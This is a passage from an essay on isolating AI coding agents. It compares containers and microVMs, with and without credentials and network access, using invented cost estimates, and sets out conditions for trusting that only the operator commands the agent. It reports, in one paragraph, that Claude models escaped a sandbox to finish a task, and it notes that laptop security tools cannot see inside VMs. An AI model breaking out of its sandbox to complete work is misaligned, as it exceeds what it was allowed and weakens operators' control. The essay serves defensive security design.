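With the other numbers unchanged, the container becomes the worse choice if the chance of escape exceeds about 15% or the host is worth more than about $1.6 million. It also becomes the worse choice if the credentials are worth less than about $6,300, because removing them then gains little.

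The microVM without credentials or open network access is best in every row, so an operator who can take both measures should. On the private laptop with an updated kernel, removing the credentials and open network access saves $600, while replacing the container with a microVM saves only $76. On the shared server, switching to a microVM saves $1,900.

The real values of e are unknown and may be rising. Anthropic has seen Claude models escape a sandbox to complete a task, without any attacker, and the UK's cybersecurity centre warns that agents may find weaknesses in the controls around them. But Anthropic also says that the standard barriers in its products, such as gVisor and virtual machines, have held, while software it wrote around them has failed. That suggests escapes through the barrier are still rarer than misuse of what the agent can already reach.

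### Does strong isolation cost too much?

Speed is a weak objection to isolation for most agents. NVIDIA's team says the overhead of a virtual machine is often modest compared with the time spent waiting for the model. But Wang and Zheng point out that setting up a container or microVM can take disproportionately long for a Python command that runs in 50 milliseconds. With Docker, such a command would take about six times as long, unless the operator keeps one sandbox open for the session.

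Operators may not need to build the sandbox themselves. According to *SideKernel*, hosted services such as E2B and Vercel Sandbox run agents in Firecracker microVMs.

Reliability and visibility can be bigger problems. In Cowork's first version, the whole agent ran inside the virtual machine, so the product was unusable if the virtual machine failed to start. Anthropic moved the agent's loop outside and kept only code execution inside. Companies also found that the security software on their laptops couldn't monitor activity inside the virtual machine. Anthropic lets administrators retrieve event logs afterwards, which it admits is not the same as live monitoring.

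Isolation can also make an agent more useful. When Anthropic added a sandbox to Claude Code, permission prompts fell by 84%, because the agent no longer had to ask about actions confined to the sandbox. In *Coding Agents in KVM*, the agent can have administrative powers because the operator can replace the virtual machine if something goes wrong.

Most of the lost usefulness comes from restricting the network and credentials. The Five Eyes agencies recommend starting with little access and adding more in stages. Doing so at least shows the operator which restrictions get in the way, and some may not be worth keeping. In the invented laptop example, removing credentials and open network access from the microVM saves $600 a year. If a developer lost an hour a week as a result, at $50 an hour, the restriction would cost $2,600 a year. If the credentials could cause a $5 million loss, however,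 the same restriction would save about $60,000 a year, far more than the lost time would cost.

### When the trusted-operator assumption is reasonable

An operator can reasonably assume that nobody else commands the agent if all of these conditions hold:

- Everything the agent reads comes from the operator or from people the operator would allow to run commands on the machine. This includes library code, error messages, instruction files, saved memories and prompts that someone else wrote.
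- Software enforces that limit. The agent has no web access or inbox, and nothing updates its files automatically, so the limit doesn't depend on the operator remembering it.
- The operator checks again before adding a tool, a library or a new kind of task.

The operator should still keep a backup and some light restrictions against accidents.

Even when these conditions fail, light isolation can be reasonable if the agent can't reach anything the operator would mind losing. For example, someone who runs an agent on a spare computer with no accounts or private files, connected to its own separate network, can let it read any web page. Other people may then be able to influence the agent, but the operator has little to lose if they do.

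The offline agent in the first deployment meets the conditions as long as its operator trusts the people who wrote its libraries. If the operator turns on web access to let it look up an error message, the agent becomes the laptop agent of the second deployment. The operator should change the boundary and remove the private files before turning on web access.
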